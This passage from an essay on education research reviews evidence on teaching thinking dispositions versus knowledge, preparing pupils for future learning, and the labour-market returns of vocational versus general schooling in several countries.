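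Together with the evidence on capacities, these results suggest that dispositions are easier to change than capacities. Memory exercises mostly improve performance on memory tasks, and education had no direct effect on working memory scores among the people born in 1936. But a few hours spent on a habit of thought have sometimes helped people with tasks they had not been taught.

But the evidence on dispositions is weaker than the evidence on working memory. Working-memory training also looked good in early studies, and most of its apparent benefits disappeared when researchers used better comparison groups. There are fewer studies of dispositions, and in some of them the teachers who rated the pupils probably knew who had taken the course. A disposition may also affect thinking in only one kind of situation. Baron suspects that schools have taught pupils to respect people who hold other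 opinions, but that this may not affect how they think about their own health or a broken toilet.

### The case for knowledge first

E. D. Hirsch, an American literary scholar, and Daniel Willingham, a cognitive psychologist, argue that schools should prioritize teaching pupils about the world. They do not oppose critical thinking, but they believe people can think critically only about subjects they know something about, so lessons in thinking skills are often a poor use of time.

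Much of Hirsch's case concerns reading, which he argues is a less general skill than it seems. Once children can read the words on a page, their understanding depends heavily on what they already know. In an experiment he often cites, Recht and Leslie (1988) asked 64 pupils of about 13 to read an account of half an inning of baseball. Poor readers who knew a lot about baseball remembered and understood more of it than good readers who knew little. Writers leave out what they expect readers to know, and a reader who can't fill the gaps has to puzzle over each sentence.

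Willingham makes a similar argument about reasoning in *Critical Thinking: Why Is It So Hard to Teach?* (2007). A problem has a surface, such as its topic, and a deep structure, which determines how to solve it. People easily notice the surface but usually need to know a subject well to notice the structure. Advice such as "look at the question from both sides" is easy to memorise, but a pupil who knows nothing about the other side cannot follow it.

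In one of his examples, a treasure hunter has to explore a cave near a beach without getting lost, and has only a flashlight and a bag. About 75% of American students worked out that he could fill the bag with sand and leave a trail, but only 25% of Chinese students did. The Americans had grown up with the story of Hansel and Gretel. On another problem, which resembled a traditional Chinese tale, the Chinese students did better.

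Knowledge also eases the limits of working memory. A chess master can remember a position because he sees a few familiar groups of pieces where a beginner sees twenty separate pieces. New facts are easier to remember when they connect to old ones, so pupils who know more also learn more. Hirsch concludes that schools which neglect knowledge do the most harm to poor children, whose parents are less able to supply it at home. Consistent with this, Sala and Gobet recommend that curricula concentrate on particular disciplines rather than on problem-solving in general.

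Hirsch's programme as a whole has some experimental support. Nine Colorado schools that use his Core Knowledge curriculum had more applicants than places, so they admitted pupils by lottery. Grissmer and colleagues (2023) followed 2,310 applicants and estimated that attending one of these schools raised reading scores by 0.47 standard deviations between the third and sixth grades, which is a large effect. But the lotteries decided which school a child attended, not just which curriculum, so some of the benefit may have come from the teachers, the other pupils or the way the schools were run.

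Hirsch's account of reading strengthens the case for teaching a little of everything, because broad knowledge gives a pupil a start on more of the subjects she might have to read about. The account also explains some far transfer, such as the American students' use of a fairy tale to solve a problem about a cave.

The case for teaching knowledge is weaker when it implies that knowledge is enough. Nisbett's students improved on problems from fields the lesson had not covered, and Perkins's students already knew the arguments they failed to mention. The baseball experiment also does not show which knowledge to teach, because knowing about baseball would not have helped those pupils with an account of cricket. Schools that accept the argument still have to guess which knowledge will remain useful, though this is fairly safe for much of arithmetic, history and science.

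### Preparation for future learning

Ordinary transfer tests give people a new problem and no help, but in life people facing a new problem can usually ask questions, look things up and try again. In *Rethinking Transfer* (1999), John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz therefore suggested measuring what education achieves by testing how well it prepares people to learn something new.

In one study, fifth-graders and college students planned how to save the bald eagle from extinction. Both groups' plans were poor, so by the usual test the college students had gained little from their extra years of education. But when the researchers asked both groups what they would want to find out, the children asked how big eagles are and what they eat. The college students asked what kind of ecosystem eagles need and what threatens it, so they were much more likely to learn something useful.

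In *Inventing to Prepare for Future Learning*, Schwartz and Martin (2004) tested the idea with ninth-graders. Some pupils tried to invent a way to compare results on different scales, such as a high jump and a long jump, and mostly failed. A teacher showed the others a method, which they then practised. A later test included a worked example of the right method for half of each group. About 60% of the pupils who had tried to invent a method and then saw the example solved a related problem, compared with about 30% in the other groups. Without the example, the test would have shown no advantage from trying to invent a method.

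Sinha and Kapur (2021) combined 53 studies comparing pupils who attempted problems before a lesson with pupils who had the lesson first. Attempting the problems first improved understanding and transfer by 0.36 standard deviations on average, although the youngest pupils did not benefit. Most of these studies lasted hours or days, so they show that one lesson can prepare pupils for the next, but not that it can prepare them for a new occupation decades later.

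This approach fits the argument from an unpredictable future better than a test of immediate performance does. The *New York Times* needed printers who could learn to use a computer, even if they couldn't use one at first sight. The approach is also compatible with Hirsch's emphasis on knowledge, since the college students presumably asked better questions about eagles because they had studied some biology.

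### Vocational and general education over a working life

Economists can follow people for much longer than psychologists usually do. Vocational education trains pupils for a particular occupation, while general education teaches academic subjects. If specific skills become obsolete sooner than general ones, people with a vocational education should do better at first than people with a general education, and worse later.

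*General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Lifecycle* (Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues, 2017) found that in eleven countries, young people with vocational education were more likely to have a job than those with general education, but the advantage shrank with age and eventually reversed. The pattern was strongest in countries with large apprenticeship systems, such as Germany, Denmark and Switzerland.

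The two groups differ in other ways, since pupils with better grades tend to choose general education. Studying how the gap changes with age removes the effect of differences that stay constant, as in the study of Indian farmers. But older people went to school earlier. If general schools were more selective in 1960 than in 1990, their older graduates would do relatively well for reasons unrelated to what they had studied. To check, the researchers looked at Austrian workers who had lost their jobs when a plant closed, and found a similar change with age.

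A benefit that fades can still be worth having. Suppose vocational training adds €2,000 a year to a worker's pay from age 20 to 45 and subtracts €2,000 a year from 45 to 65. The worker ends up €10,000 ahead, and has the extra money when young and perhaps raising a family.

University degrees can lose value in the same way. Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, measured how quickly the skills in American job advertisements changed between 2007 and 2019. The skills employers wanted changed especially fast for graduates in computer science, engineering and business. These graduates started with much higher pay than others, but their advantage fell by roughly half in the first ten years, though their degrees still paid well. Each year, new graduates arrived with the latest skills, while some of what older workers had learned lost its value.

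General and specific skills may also depend on each other. In *Skill dependencies uncover nested human capital*, Hosseinioun, Neffke and colleagues (2025) analysed which skills American occupations require together, along with 70 million job changes. Many specialised skills appeared almost only in occupations that also required certain general ones, and these specialised skills tended to pay best. The data suggest that a worker who skips the general skills will find fewer specialities open to her, though they do not show that learning those skills first caused the higher pay.

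### Results from Finland, Romania and Sweden

Comparisons based on admission rules and reforms are better than those based on pupils' own choices, and their results are less favourable to general education. *Labor Market Returns to Vocational Secondary Education* (Silliman and Virtanen, 2022) compared Finnish applicants who narrowly got into vocational secondary schools with similar applicants who narrowly missed and went to general schools. Admission to the vocational track raised annual income at age 31 by about 7%, and the advantage showed no sign of shrinking. The applicants admitted to it were also no more likely to work in occupations at risk from automation.

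The Finnish result is compatible with the findings of Hanushek and colleagues, because the disadvantages they found came mostly in the second half of working life. The result also applies to pupils on the borderline between the two tracks. Someone who struggles with academic subjects may learn more from a trade, including more transferable skills.

Romania provides an unusually direct test of how people cope with an unforeseen environment. In 1973 its communist government moved many pupils from vocational to general schooling. Malamud and Pop-Eleches (2010), in *General Education versus Vocational Training*, compared men just young enough to fall under the new rules with men slightly too old. The men were about 30 when the regime fell in 1989 and the planned economy began to give way to a market one, a change their schooling had not prepared them for. Those with more general education were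 less likely to do manual or craft work, but they were no more likely to have a job and earned about the same.

General education should have been particularly valuable in those conditions, so this result counts against the claim that it reliably makes people adaptable. General ability may still have been useful in the new economy. The men may have gained little of it from the change of school, or vocational schools may have taught just as much.

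Sweden lengthened some vocational courses in the late 1980s and added more academic content. Hall found that pupils who had taken the longer courses were no less likely to be unemployed in the recession of 2008 to 2010 than those who had taken the shorter ones (*Does more general education reduce the risk of future unemployment?*, 2016). Pupils with low grades were more likely to be unemployed if they had taken the longer courses, probably because more of them had dropped out.
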